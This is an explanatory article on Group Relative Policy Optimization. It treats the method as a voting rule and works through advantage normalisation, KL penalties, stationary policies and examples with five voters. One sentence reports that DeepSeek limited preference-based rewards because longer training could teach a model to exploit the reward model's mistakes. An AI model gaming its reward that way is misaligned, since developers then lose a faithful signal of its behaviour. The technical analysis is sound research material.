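# Whose Preferences GRPO Aggregates: Group-Relative Training of Language Models Read as Social Choice

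## How GRPO scores answers, and what it means to call that a vote

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains large language models by trial and error. The model produces several answers to the same question, an outside standard scores them, and training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method in 2024. Developers use it mostly to teach models mathematics, programming and step-by-step reasoning, and sometimes to make their answers more helpful or safer. Because GRPO turns several scores into one change of behaviour, researchers have begun to study it as a rule for combining preferences, the way economists and political theorists study elections. Accounts differ on whose preferences it combines.

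### From prompt to update

A language model continues a text (the prompt) one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For any prompt, then, the model defines a probability distribution over answers, called the policy and written π.

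Reinforcement learning changes the policy using a reward, a number attached to each answer. In mathematics a program can compare the final answer with the known solution, and in programming it can run the code against tests, but no such check exists for a letter of condolence. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual alternative. People recognise good behaviour far more easily than they can specify it, so developers ask them to compare pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. A judge model or a user can also supply the reward. The term "reward source" covers all of these.

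An update is a small change to the model's parameters that raises the probability of well-rewarded answers. Since the same parameters produce every answer, the update also changes the probabilities of similar answers to other prompts.

Many set-ups also keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy π_ref, and subtract a penalty of strength β when the new policy departs from it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains that a reward model learns from answers of the kind the starting model gives, so the penalty keeps training within the range where the reward model's scores are accurate. An answer checker is not limited to such a range, so the paper drops the penalty.

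### One step of GRPO

For each prompt, GRPO samples G answers from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, used 64 answers per prompt, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on DeepSeek's reasoning model, used 16. The reward source then scores each answer, giving rewards r_1 to r_G.

Next the program subtracts the group's mean. A reward of 0.7 means little until one knows what is usual for that prompt, and the mean supplies the comparison. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, std(r), the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The result is the answer's advantage:

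A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If only the first of four answers to a mathematics problem is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Advantage squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 3 |
| 2 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | 1/3 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | 1/3 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | 1/3 |
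| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The last column shows 4 because the squared advantages of any group whose rewards differ sum to G, whatever the rewards were. Their sum equals the sum of (r_i − mean)² divided by std(r)², and by the definition of the standard deviation, the numerator is G times the denominator. (Software that divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation gets a sum of G − 1 instead.) A right answer worth 100 points would have produced exactly the same advantages as a right answer worth 1.

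The exception is a tied group. If all four answers are wrong, or all four right, every distance from the mean is zero and so is the standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, set the resulting 0/0 to zero, so the rewards from that group contribute nothing to the update. If the policy answers correctly with probability p (the pass rate), a group of G answers ties with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight answers, that is under 1% at a pass rate of one half and about 66% at a pass rate of 5%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated that 44% of groups would tie at G = 8 across a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates.

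The advantages now drive the update. Write o_i for an answer, π_old for the policy that produced the group, and ρ_i for the ratio π(o_i)/π_old(o_i), which shows how far the new policy has moved on that answer. The program adjusts the parameters to increase the group's average of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i) A_i) − β D_i

A positive advantage makes it worthwhile to raise an answer's probability, a negative one to lower it. The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε a number the developer sets, so that pushing an answer further in the favoured direction brings no extra gain. The last term is the penalty for departure:

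D_i = π_ref(o_i)/π(o_i) − log(π_ref(o_i)/π(o_i)) − 1

The KL penalty is zero where the policy and the reference policy give the answer the same probability and positive everywhere else. It also applies to tied groups, so when β is above zero, training can still pull the model back towards its starting point on a prompt where equal rewards provide no training signal.

*DeepSeekMath* applies this formula token by token and divides each answer's contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* criticizes both that division and the division by the standard deviation, and removes them to produce Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). Dividing by length spreads a long wrong answer's penalty over more tokens, so each token is penalized less. The paper compares the two methods by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer after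 the reward gains had slowed. Wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO.

The other removal matters more for whose preferences count. It leaves a mean-only version, with advantage r_i − mean(r). In the worked group, the advantages become 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each of the three wrong ones, and their squares sum to 0.75. For a group with two right and two wrong answers, the sum would be 1. Under standard GRPO, the sum is 4 for both groups. The mean-only version also keeps the units of the reward, so a right answer worth 100 points has a hundred times the effect of one worth 1 point.

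Subtracting the mean is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to an older method called leave-one-out, which compares each answer with the average of the other answers in its group. Under leave-one-out, the right answer scores 1 and each wrong one −1/3, which are the mean-only advantages multiplied by 4/3. Bay and Yearick prove that the factor is G/(G − 1) in general, and that changing the step size absorbs it. They conclude that dividing by the standard deviation is the only step in computing the advantage that changes the training objective.

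### Where the method came from and which versions are in use

GRPO was designed to save memory and computation. The standard method before it, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well the model is likely to do. Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek replaced that network with the group's average score. *DeepSeekMath* also gives a principled reason for the change, which comes close to the language of voting. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same question, so it makes sense to use their scores comparatively. Training on about 144,000 questions with a β of 0.04 brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 51.7% on MATH, a test of competition problems.

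*DeepSeek-R1* applied the method on a much larger scale. Its first model, R1-Zero, was trained only with rule-based rewards, one for a correct result and one for the required format, and rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. R1 itself had a further stage intended to align it with human preferences. The reward model for helpfulness in that stage was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, each judged four times by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, with the order of the answers shuffled. So even in the best-known use of GRPO, it is unclear how far the "human preferences" were those of any human. The stage ran for 1,700 steps, and the developers used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because longer exposure could teach the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

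GRPO is still widely used. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) calls it the most widely deployed lower-variance alternative to REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this family, for training on code and mathematics with checkable answers. DeepSeek reports that for its 2026 V4 models it used GRPO to train separate specialists for different domains, then merged them into one model by distillation. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe such merging as the year's general trend. A released model's behaviour may therefore depend partly on a second combining step after GRPO.

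GRPO has several variants. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, covers Dr. GRPO, leave-one-out and DAPO in its chapter on repairs. DAPO discards tied groups, raises the upper clipping limit and averages over tokens instead of answers. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) tests its own addition on DAPO, GSPO and CISPO. GSPO computes the ratio ρ for the whole answer instead of for each token, and CISPO clips the ratio so that every token still contributes to the update. Without the addition, the three variants scored between 42.4 and 45.2 on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. GSPO and CISPO don't change the comparison within the group, so for the purposes of social choice they are still GRPO.

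Two settings do matter for those purposes: the division by standard deviation and the penalty's weight, β. Only the default for β has changed. *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*, from the popular training toolkit Unsloth, lists division by each group's standard deviation as the default, with division across the whole batch, or none, as options. *DeepSeek-R1* had already cut β to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the reference was the starting model only for the first 400 steps. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) cite a default β of 0.04 in TRL, Hugging Face's training library. TRL's *grpo trainer* documentation now gives the default as zero, and the software no longer loads a reference policy unless the developer asks for one.

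### An election with five voters

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. In this theory, an election has voters, candidates, ballots that record the voters' preferences, and a rule that turns the ballots into an outcome.

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether to tell a friend that they dislike her fiancé. Five people must choose among three answers. Answer A is a plain yes, B advises waiting and asking the friend some questions first, and C declines to give advice. Three people rank them A, B, C. The other two find A reckless and rank them B, C, A.

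Majority rule decides any contest between two candidates, and answer A beats B by three votes to two. The preference margin γ of A over B is the share of voters who prefer A minus the share who prefer B, which here is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A also beats C by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, the candidate that beats each of the others head-to-head by majority vote.

The Borda count gives a candidate two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B, which nobody puts last, wins, whereas majority rule picks A, the first choice of three voters. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, points out that the same ballots can produce different winners under different rules, and that choosing the rule is itself a value judgment.

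Halpern and colleagues use a version of the Borda score better suited to language models, which is the probability that a random voter prefers the answer to an opponent drawn at random from a stated distribution. If each answer's two rivals are equally likely to be drawn, A scores 0.6, B scores 0.7 and C scores 0.2, the same order as before. But the result now depends on how often each answer is drawn as the opponent. If C is drawn 10% of the time and A and B 45% each, and an answer drawn against itself gets half a win, then A scores 0.555 and B scores 0.505, so A wins. The voters' preferences are the same in both cases, but B led in the first because every voter preferred it to C, and C is drawn less often in the second.

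A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over candidates that no other distribution beats on average in head-to-head comparison. In this election it puts all its weight on A, because A beats every other answer. If one of the three supporters of A switches to the ranking C, A, B, then A beats B by three to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. The majorities now form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 3/5 and B and C 1/5 each, and against any of the three answers it wins as often as it loses. A lottery is a natural outcome for a language model, whose policy is already a probability distribution over answers.

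All of these rules use rankings. A ballot can also carry scores, which record how much a voter cares. In the original example, the voters could keep the same rankings and mark each answer out of ten. If the three supporters of A give it 6, with 5 for B and 0 for C, and the other two give B 10, C 8 and A 0, the totals are 18 for A, 35 for B and 16 for C. If the three feel strongly and give A 10, B 2 and C 0, the totals become 30, 26 and 16. The utilitarian rule chooses the answer with the highest total, so it picks B in the first case and A in the second, although every voter's ranking is the same in both. This method assumes that one person's 10 means as much as another's.

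GRPO's rewards are scores of this kind, and it keeps part of their intensity. Rewards of 10, 9, 0 and 0 give the second answer an advantage of 0.89. Rewards of 10, 1, 0 and 0 put the four answers in the same order, but the second answer's advantage is now −0.42, so training makes it less likely instead of more likely. Relative gaps within a group therefore affect training, but dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale of the scores. In groups of two, as Vojnovic and Yun note, the better answer gets +1 and the worse −1 however close their rewards were.

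Vojnovic and Yun also rewrite the advantage in a form that resembles an election score. An answer's reward minus the group mean is the average of r_i − r_j over all the answers j in the group, or the answer's average lead over its competitors. This is similar to a Borda score, which averages wins against opponents from a stated distribution, except that GRPO averages leads and the policy itself draws the opponents.

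### Four answers to "whose preferences?"

This scoring does not show that anyone has voted. The sampled answers are the candidates, and they are pieces of text with no preferences about which should win. When a checker marks a sum right or wrong, the checker is the closest thing to a voter, and with only one voter there is nothing to combine. Combining preferences requires at least one more source of them, and there are four places to look.

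On the first account, from Vojnovic and Yun, GRPO combines the reward source's preferences with those of the reference policy by scaling the reference probability of each answer up or down according to its expected advantage. On the second, the reward source's preferences are combined with those in the model's own samples, since the answers the model tends to give set the standard that each answer has to beat. On the third, the voters are the users behind different prompts, because every update sums over many groups and the normalisation sets each group's weight. On the fourth, people's disagreements were settled earlier, in the data and rules that fixed the reward, and GRPO only carries out the result. An ordinary reward model, for instance, tends to rank answers by their Borda scores.

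| Whose preferences? | Voters | Candidates | Ballots | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward source's and the starting model's | The reward source and the reference policy | Possible answers to one prompt | Rewards, and the reference policy's probabilities | Advantage weighed against a penalty of strength β |
| Those implied by the model's own samples | The current policy, alongside the reward source | The answers sampled for one prompt | How often the policy gives each answer, and the rewards | Each answer's lead over the group average |
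| Those of the users behind different prompts | The users whose prompts and judgments enter training | Ways the model could behave across prompts | The rewards in each user's groups | Sum of the updates, after normalisation |
| Only those fixed before GRPO begins | Annotators, and the people who write guidelines and checkers | Answers compared or labelled in advance | Pairwise choices, labels and tests | Whatever procedure produced the reward |

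The accounts overlap in places. The first needs a kind of second voter that is missing when β is zero, while the second applies equally well to any set-up. The fourth is strongest when a reward model stands in for many people, and is less useful when the reward is for getting a sum right.

"Minority" can describe answers that the model seldom gives or users whose preferences are rare in the population. In the election above, the model might give C most often, although none of the five voters ranks it first, and B, the favourite of the two-person minority, might also be common. So evidence that training suppresses rare answers is not yet evidence that it overrides a minority of people.

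*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a different method that is also called GRPO. Its groups consist of people, such as the members of one demographic category, and it learns directly from each group's recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model. It gives more weight to the groups that the model serves worst, to improve the result for the worst-off group. Group Relative Policy Optimization has no such protection, because its groups consist of answers, and the program forms them without information about who prefers what.

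## The view that GRPO combines a reward with the starting model

Vojnovic and Yun hold that GRPO combines the reward source's preferences with those of the reference policy. To find the rule it follows, they derive a formula for the stationary policies, those that a further GRPO update leaves unchanged, and compare it with older ways of combining opinions.

### The policy that training settles on

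The analysis makes three assumptions. First, it ignores clipping, which is reasonable when steps are small enough to keep the ratio ρ inside the permitted range. Second, it lets the policy be any probability distribution over the answers the reference policy can give, separately for each prompt, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Third, it treats the policy that samples the group and the policy being trained as the same, because a stationary policy does not change.

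The objective for one prompt then has two parts, a reward preference and a penalty:

(expected advantage of an answer drawn from π) − β × (expected penalty)

Write A(o) for the expected advantage of answer o in a group whose other G − 1 members come from the sampling policy. Moving a little probability onto o increases the first part at the rate A(o). It increases the penalty at the rate 1 − π_ref(o)/π(o), a result explained below. Since probabilities sum to one, a gain for one answer is a loss for others, so the policy is stationary only if the net rate is the same number λ for every answer it gives:

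A(o) − β(1 − π_ref(o)/π(o)) = λ

Multiplying both sides by π(o) and adding up over all answers removes the penalty, because π and π_ref each sum to one. This leaves λ equal to the average advantage of an answer drawn from π. That average is zero, because the advantages in every group sum to zero. So

π(o) = π_ref(o) / (1 − A(o)/β)

An answer with an expected advantage of zero keeps the probability it had in the starting model. An expected advantage of β/2 doubles the probability, and one of −β halves it. No answer that the policy gives can have an expected advantage of β or more, so with β = 0.04 training has to continue until even the best answers are barely ahead of their groups. Their lead shrinks because A(o) depends on the policy, and as a good answer becomes common, it is mostly compared with copies of itself.

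The equation can also take the form π(o) = π_ref(o) + π(o)A(o)/β. The stationary policy is the reference policy with some probability moved from answers with below-average rewards to answers with above-average ones.

### The contrast with standard RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of training a policy against a reward model, maximises the expected reward minus β times the direct KL penalty, KL(π, π_ref), and its solution is

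π(o) proportional to π_ref(o) · exp(r(o)/β)

This is logarithmic pooling, which combines probability distributions by a weighted geometric average. Here the reference policy has weight 1, and a distribution that gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r) has weight 1/β.

*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2018) compares logarithmic pooling, which it calls geometric pooling, with linear pooling, which takes an ordinary weighted average. Suppose two equally weighted forecasters put the chance of a flood at 50% and 0.01%. Linear pooling gives about 25%, while logarithmic pooling gives about 1%. Because logarithmic pooling multiplies probabilities, either party can come close to vetoing an answer by giving it a very low probability.

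In Pettigrew's definition the weights sum to one, so two forecasters who both say 60% get a pooled forecast of 60%. RLHF combines the reference policy and the reward distribution with a similar formula, but its weights sum to 1 + 1/β, which is 26 when β is 0.04. The trained policy can therefore be far more extreme than either of them. If both give an answer a probability of 60%, the trained policy gives that answer 99.997% of the time.

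GRPO's formula differs from this one in two ways. The reward enters through the advantage, which depends on the rest of the group, and the reference probability is divided by 1 − A/β instead of multiplied by an exponential. Pettigrew's results make the second difference less surprising. Minimizing the weighted average KL divergence from the combined distribution to each opinion gives geometric pooling, while minimizing it from each opinion to the combined distribution gives linear pooling. GRPO's penalty uses the second direction, but GRPO isn't linear pooling, because it doesn't treat the reward as a distribution and measure a divergence from it.

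### Why the penalty has the reverse gradient

The direct penalty KL(π, π_ref) is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from the current policy. The reverse penalty KL(π_ref, π) is the average of log(π_ref/π) over answers drawn from the reference policy. An answer that the current policy has abandoned drops out of the direct average, so abandoning it costs little. It stays in the reverse average, where the cost grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. (Many machine-learning papers use the names the other way round and call the direct penalty "reverse KL" and the other one "forward KL".)

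DeepSeek presented GRPO's penalty as an estimate of the direct divergence. The penalty on a sampled answer o is u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref(o)/π(o). The average of u over answers drawn from π is 1, so the first and last terms cancel and the average penalty is exactly KL(π, π_ref).

However, training uses the penalty's gradient, and the estimate gets this gradient wrong. The software differentiates the formula while holding the sampled answers fixed, which gives (1 − u) times the gradient of log π(o). Averaged over answers from π, the first term is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Since u = π_ref/π, the second term becomes the average of −∇log π(o) over answers drawn from π_ref, which is the gradient of KL(π_ref, π). The direct divergence also depends on π through which answers are sampled, and the calculation leaves out that dependence.

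Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, reached the same result independently, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) contains a short derivation of it. Tang and Munos call the restraining effect "completely incidental". The term u − 1 is in the formula only to reduce noise, and multiplying it by any number leaves the divergence estimate correct on average. But this also multiplies the gradient by that number, so if the number is zero, nothing holds the policy near its starting point. In their small simulations, the policy converged to βπ_ref/(c − r), where c is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Vojnovic and Yun's formula reduces to the same expression for the mean-only version with large groups. They say it's unclear whether DeepSeek intended the reverse form.

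### Two possible answers

The formula defines the policy in terms of itself, since A(o) depends on π, but for a question with two answers it has an explicit solution. Let a be the better answer, x its probability in the stationary policy and q its probability in the starting model. For groups of two, where GRPO amounts to pairwise comparison, the condition is

β(x − q) = γ x(1 − x)

where γ is the preference margin of a over b. With k = β/γ, the solution is

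x = ½ [1 − k + √((1 − k)² + 4kq)]

For very large groups the condition becomes β(x − q) = √(x(1 − x)), and the solution is

x = [2β²q + 1 + √(1 + 4β²q(1 − q))] / [2(1 + β²)]

If each answer's reward is fixed, the better answer wins every comparison, so γ = 1. Neither formula then depends on the size of the reward gap. With β = 0.04 and a starting model that gives the two answers equally often, the better answer's final probability is 0.980 in groups of two and 0.9996 in very large groups, whether the gap is 1 or 0.01. With the same β, RLHF gives it a probability of 0.924 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.562 for a gap of 0.01.

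The table separates the effect of dividing by the standard deviation from the effect of the penalty's direction. Each entry is the better answer's final probability. The values in the row for G = 16 come from solving the general condition numerically.

| Method | Penalty | Gap of 1 | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, G = 2 | Reverse | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Standard GRPO, G = 16 | Reverse | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
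| Standard GRPO, very large G | Reverse | 0.9996 | 0.9996 | 0.9996 |
| Mean-only version, very large G | Reverse | 0.980 | 0.839 | 0.562 |
| RLHF | Direct | Above 0.9999999999 | 0.924 | 0.562 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the result independent of the size of the gap. Without this division, a small gap leaves the starting model with nearly as much influence as it has in RLHF, and the penalty's direction matters only when the gap is large compared with β.

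The starting model's influence is easier to see if its own preference varies. Here β is again 0.04.

| Better answer's probability in the starting model | GRPO, G = 2 | GRPO, very large G | RLHF, gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.960 | 0.998 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.9996 | 0.924 |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 0.99998 | 0.991 |

In RLHF, a starting model that almost never gives the better answer can keep that answer rare. In GRPO, raising the better answer's starting probability from one in a thousand to nine in ten changes its final probability by less than four percentage points. As long as the starting probability is above zero, the final probability is at least 1 − β/γ in groups of two and at least 1/(1 + β²) in very large groups. A starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero, so the starting model can veto an answer by never giving it but otherwise has very little influence. Vojnovic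 and Yun conclude that at a β of 0.04 the result may mostly reflect the reward.

These figures depend on rewards without noise. In the election with five voters, three preferred answer A to answer B and two preferred B. If a randomly chosen voter judges each pair, the margin γ becomes 0.2. With equal starting probabilities and groups of two, A ends with a probability of 0.910 and B with 0.090, which is much more than B would keep if a fixed reward model always scored A higher.

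Vojnovic and Yun state that for large groups, the result depends only on which of the two answers has the higher expected reward. But their derivation computes the standard deviation from the difference between the two averages and leaves out variation in the rewards that a single answer receives. Suppose 60% of voters approve of A and 40% approve of B, and each sampled answer gets a 1 or a 0 from one random voter. The standard deviation is then about 0.49, and the general condition gives A a probability of about 0.95 instead of 0.9996. If the rewards come from people with varied preferences, their disagreement weakens the push towards the majority's answer.

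### What the losing answer keeps

At β = 0.04 and G = 2, the losing answer in the example keeps about 2% of the probability. With everything else unchanged, using the direct penalty multiplies the better answer's starting odds by exp(γ/β), or e²⁵, which reduces the losing answer's probability to about 10⁻¹¹.

In very large groups, the direct penalty can fail to stop the policy from becoming certain of the better answer. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is below about 1.5, no stationary policy exists between the starting point and certainty, so training raises the probability of the better answer to 1. Above that value there are two such policies. Vojnovic and Yun describe both as maxima, but their equation suggests that only the lower one is stable. With β = 2, the two policies give the better answer with probabilities 0.765 and 0.986. Training that starts from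 0.5 settles at 0.765, but a policy that is already above 0.986 moves to 1.

The reverse penalty sets a floor for any number of answers. The lowest advantage that an answer can have in a group of G is −√(G − 1), which happens when it alone falls short of G − 1 equally good answers. Putting that value into the stationary formula gives

π(o) ≥ π_ref(o) · β / (β + √(G − 1))

for every answer still in use. With β = 0.04, an answer that the starting model gave half the time keeps at least 1.9% in groups of 2, 0.5% in groups of 16 and 0.25% in groups of 64. The floor is close to the exact value when there are two answers, since the loser's share at G = 16 is 0.52%. It protects answers in proportion to how common they were at the start, regardless of how many people like them, so a view that many users hold but the starting model seldom expressed gets almost no protection.

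The floor also depends on sampling, because the penalty acts only on answers that appear in a group. If an answer's probability has fallen from 50% to 0.1%, the policy produces it about once in a thousand samples. When it does, the penalty pushes the probability back up with a weight of about 500, the ratio of the old probability to the new one. This maintains the floor on average, but a short run may never sample the answer, and then nothing directly raises its probability.

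*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support for the difference between the two directions. It compares them in its own variant of GRPO, training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. The direct penalty gave better results. The paper suggests that the reverse penalty kept the model's answers more varied than is useful for mathematics, as the floor would lead us to expect. That variety could be an advantage for questions on which people reasonably disagree.

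### How pass rates rise over repeated rounds

A stationary policy says nothing about the path towards it. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, follows that path for rewards of 0 or 1, using the direct penalty and no clipping. Each round finds the best policy given the previous round's pass rate p, and the next round starts from there. The odds of a right answer after each round are

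(odds in the starting model) × exp(1/(βs)), with s = √(p(1 − p) + δ)

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential is always greater than 1, so the pass rate after every round is above the starting model's, and so is any rate at which the process settles. Mroueh calls this success amplification. It holds for every positive β, provided that the starting pass rate is neither 0 nor 1.

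The pass rate p may not rise steadily. The multiplier is smallest when p is one half and largest near 0 and 1, so with a strong penalty the rate can overshoot. With β = 5 and a starting pass rate of 0.1%, the formula gives about 35% after one round and about 0.15% after the next. Mroueh proves convergence only when the process begins near a settling point and β is large enough there.

To test the theory, Mroueh trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with β = 0.1 and 16 answers per group. Its average pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Questions that the starting model never solved in 50 attempts hardly improved, as the theory predicts. But at this β the formula also predicts a final rate close to 100% for any question the starting model solves even one time in fifty. The measured rates moved towards the predicted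 ones but did not reach them, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical error.

The experiment can't show which penalty describes GRPO better, because both theories predict a rising pass rate. Mroueh also used Hugging Face's TRL library, which Tang and Munos list among the projects that the gradient problem may affect. The training therefore probably used the reverse gradient, while the theory assumes the direct one.

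They also agree that every right answer to a prompt gets the same multiplier, because it has the same reward. This matters more for whose preferences count. If the starting model gave one correct proof three times as often as another, the stationary policy does too. The reward source determines the total probability of right answers, which is divided among them in the starting model's proportions. When the reward can't distinguish between several acceptable answers, the starting model's preferences determine the outcome, however small β is, as long as it isn't zero.

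### How much say the starting model has in practice

TRL now sets β to zero by default. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* attributes this choice to several studies, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, that found the penalty was not essential, and it describes leaving the penalty out as common practice.

When β is zero, the stationary condition requires only that every answer the policy gives has an expected advantage of zero. Any policy whose answers all earn the same reward meets this condition, whether it repeats one right answer, spreads its probability over a thousand right answers, or is always wrong. The formula therefore no longer determines a single result, and nothing preserves the starting model's proportions among right answers. The starting model still matters, because training begins from it and the early groups contain the answers it tends to give, but it has no fixed weight against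 the reward. The claim that GRPO combines two sets of preferences by a definite rule therefore doesn't apply to these runs.

Dropping the penalty is not clearly the right default. Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics with and without it, and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts at a problem was right. On the 2024 AIME, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 46.5% with the penalty and 29.4% without it, while the 30-billion-parameter model scored 51.3% with it and 53.1% without.

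Where the penalty remains, it is often very small. With DeepSeek-R1's settings of β = 0.001 and 16 answers per group, which Hugging Face repeats in an example recipe, an answer that the starting model gave half the time has a floor of about 0.013%. DeepSeek-R1 also replaces the reference policy every 400 steps, which lowers the floor further because each floor is relative to the latest reference. If training reached the stationary policy each time, the loser in the example with β = 0.04 and groups of two would fall from 50% to 2% before the first replacement and to about 0.08% before the second.

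DeepSeek has since changed the penalty itself. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies it by the ratio π/π_old, the same correction that Vojnovic and Yun propose for turning the reverse form into the direct one. The gradient then has an additional part, because the ratio also changes with the policy. When π and π_old are equal, the two parts are

(u − log u − 1) + (1 − u) = −log u

times the gradient of log π. The terms in u cancel, and what remains is log(π/π_ref) times that gradient, as the direct divergence requires.

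DeepSeek made the change to improve stability. The old gradient gives a very large weight to a token that has become much rarer than it was in the reference policy, and DeepSeek found that the resulting noisy updates made the model's output worse. For a token at a thousandth of its reference probability, the correction reduces the weight from 999 to about 7. But the large weights also maintain the floor under losing answers, so the correction removes that protection.

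*DeepSeek-V3.2* also uses the mean-only advantage. Vojnovic and Yun show that the two changes together restore RLHF's form of pooling. In their analysis, the policy becomes proportional to π_ref · exp((1 − 1/G)r/β), so the size of the reward gap matters again. With G = 16, β = 0.04, a reward gap of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the better answer gets a probability of 0.912, close to RLHF's 0.924. But DeepSeek also reports that mathematics does better with a weak penalty or none, so the starting model's formal weight varies by subject within the same model.

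The correction produces the direct form only for each token separately. Vojnovic and Yun treat an answer as a single choice, which suits one-word answers. In a long answer, an early token affects which tokens can follow, and so affects the later penalties. Tang and Munos show that a token-by-token penalty captures at most part of the gradient for the whole answer. Without the correction, the penalty's gradient isn't even part of the gradient of any known divergence between whole answers, so the floor derived above is not guaranteed for long answers. Yao and colleagues add that weighting by π/π_old cannot supply the missing part, because that weight corrects only for which policy produced the tokens.

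According to *What Broke & Why*, nearly every implementation of GRPO still used the penalty without DeepSeek's correction in November 2026. Until libraries adopt the correction, the guide recommends subtracting β · log(π/π_ref) from the reward, which gives the gradient of the direct divergence for whole answers. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. At β = 0.05, the average relative improvement over GRPO's usual penalty was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for one model, and 16% and 4% for the other.

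Yao and colleagues tried a similar approach with standard GRPO, and training collapsed for all three model sizes. The results probably disagree because standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, while the methods Shah and colleagues used, leave-one-out and Dr. GRPO, don't. In standard GRPO, a penalty placed in the reward changes the group's mean and standard deviation, so it affects how strongly the original reward counts as well as how closely the policy stays to its starting point.

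## The view that the model's own samples set the standard

When β is zero, the starting model has no fixed weight in the result, but GRPO still compares each answer with others from the current policy. On the second account, the model's own tendencies affect the outcome through these comparisons. The reward source judges each comparison, but the policy determines which answers are compared and how often. In politics this is the power to set the agenda, which can change the winner even if all the votes stay the same.

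### Groups of two

The effect is easiest to see when G = 2. Each reward then differs from the mean by half the gap between the two rewards, and the standard deviation is also half that gap, so the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal.

An answer therefore gains 1 for every win and loses 1 for every defeat. Its expected advantage is its average preference margin over an opponent drawn from the policy:

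A(o) = sum over all answers o′ of π(o′) · γ(o, o′)

If a tie counts as half a win, this equals 2B − 1, where B is the answer's Borda score against opponents sampled from the model. These opponents change with every update, unlike in an ordinary Borda count, which fixes them in advance.

The reward source determines who votes. A fixed scoring function is a single voter, so γ is always 1, 0 or −1. If a pairwise judge picks between two answers as a randomly chosen person would, the voters are the population that person is drawn from.

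In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether comparisons this crude are enough to train a model. They compared groups of two with groups of 16 on mathematics, using three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Groups of two reached 98.1% of the average score of groups of 16, with an eighth of the sampled answers and 21% of the training time. One 7-billion-parameter model rose from 47.2% to 75.2% on the MATH-500 test with groups of two, and to 75.9% with groups of 16. Results were more mixed on the 2025 AIME when a problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 46.8% with groups of two and 56.4% with groups of 16, while the 7-billion-parameter model did better with groups of two, 38.9% against 34.2%.

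Answers in small groups often tie, so Wu and colleagues also tried drawing new answers whenever a pair tied. This version scored higher than groups of 16 and took less time.

Their paper's subtitle says that GRPO "is secretly DPO". Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on recorded pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. With rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO's update for a group of any size is

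√(p̂(1 − p̂)) × (average gradient of the right answers − average gradient of the wrong answers)

where p̂ is the share of the group that is right and each gradient is the direction that makes an answer more likely. The update is thus a sum of contrasts between right and wrong answers, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) and *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) also show.

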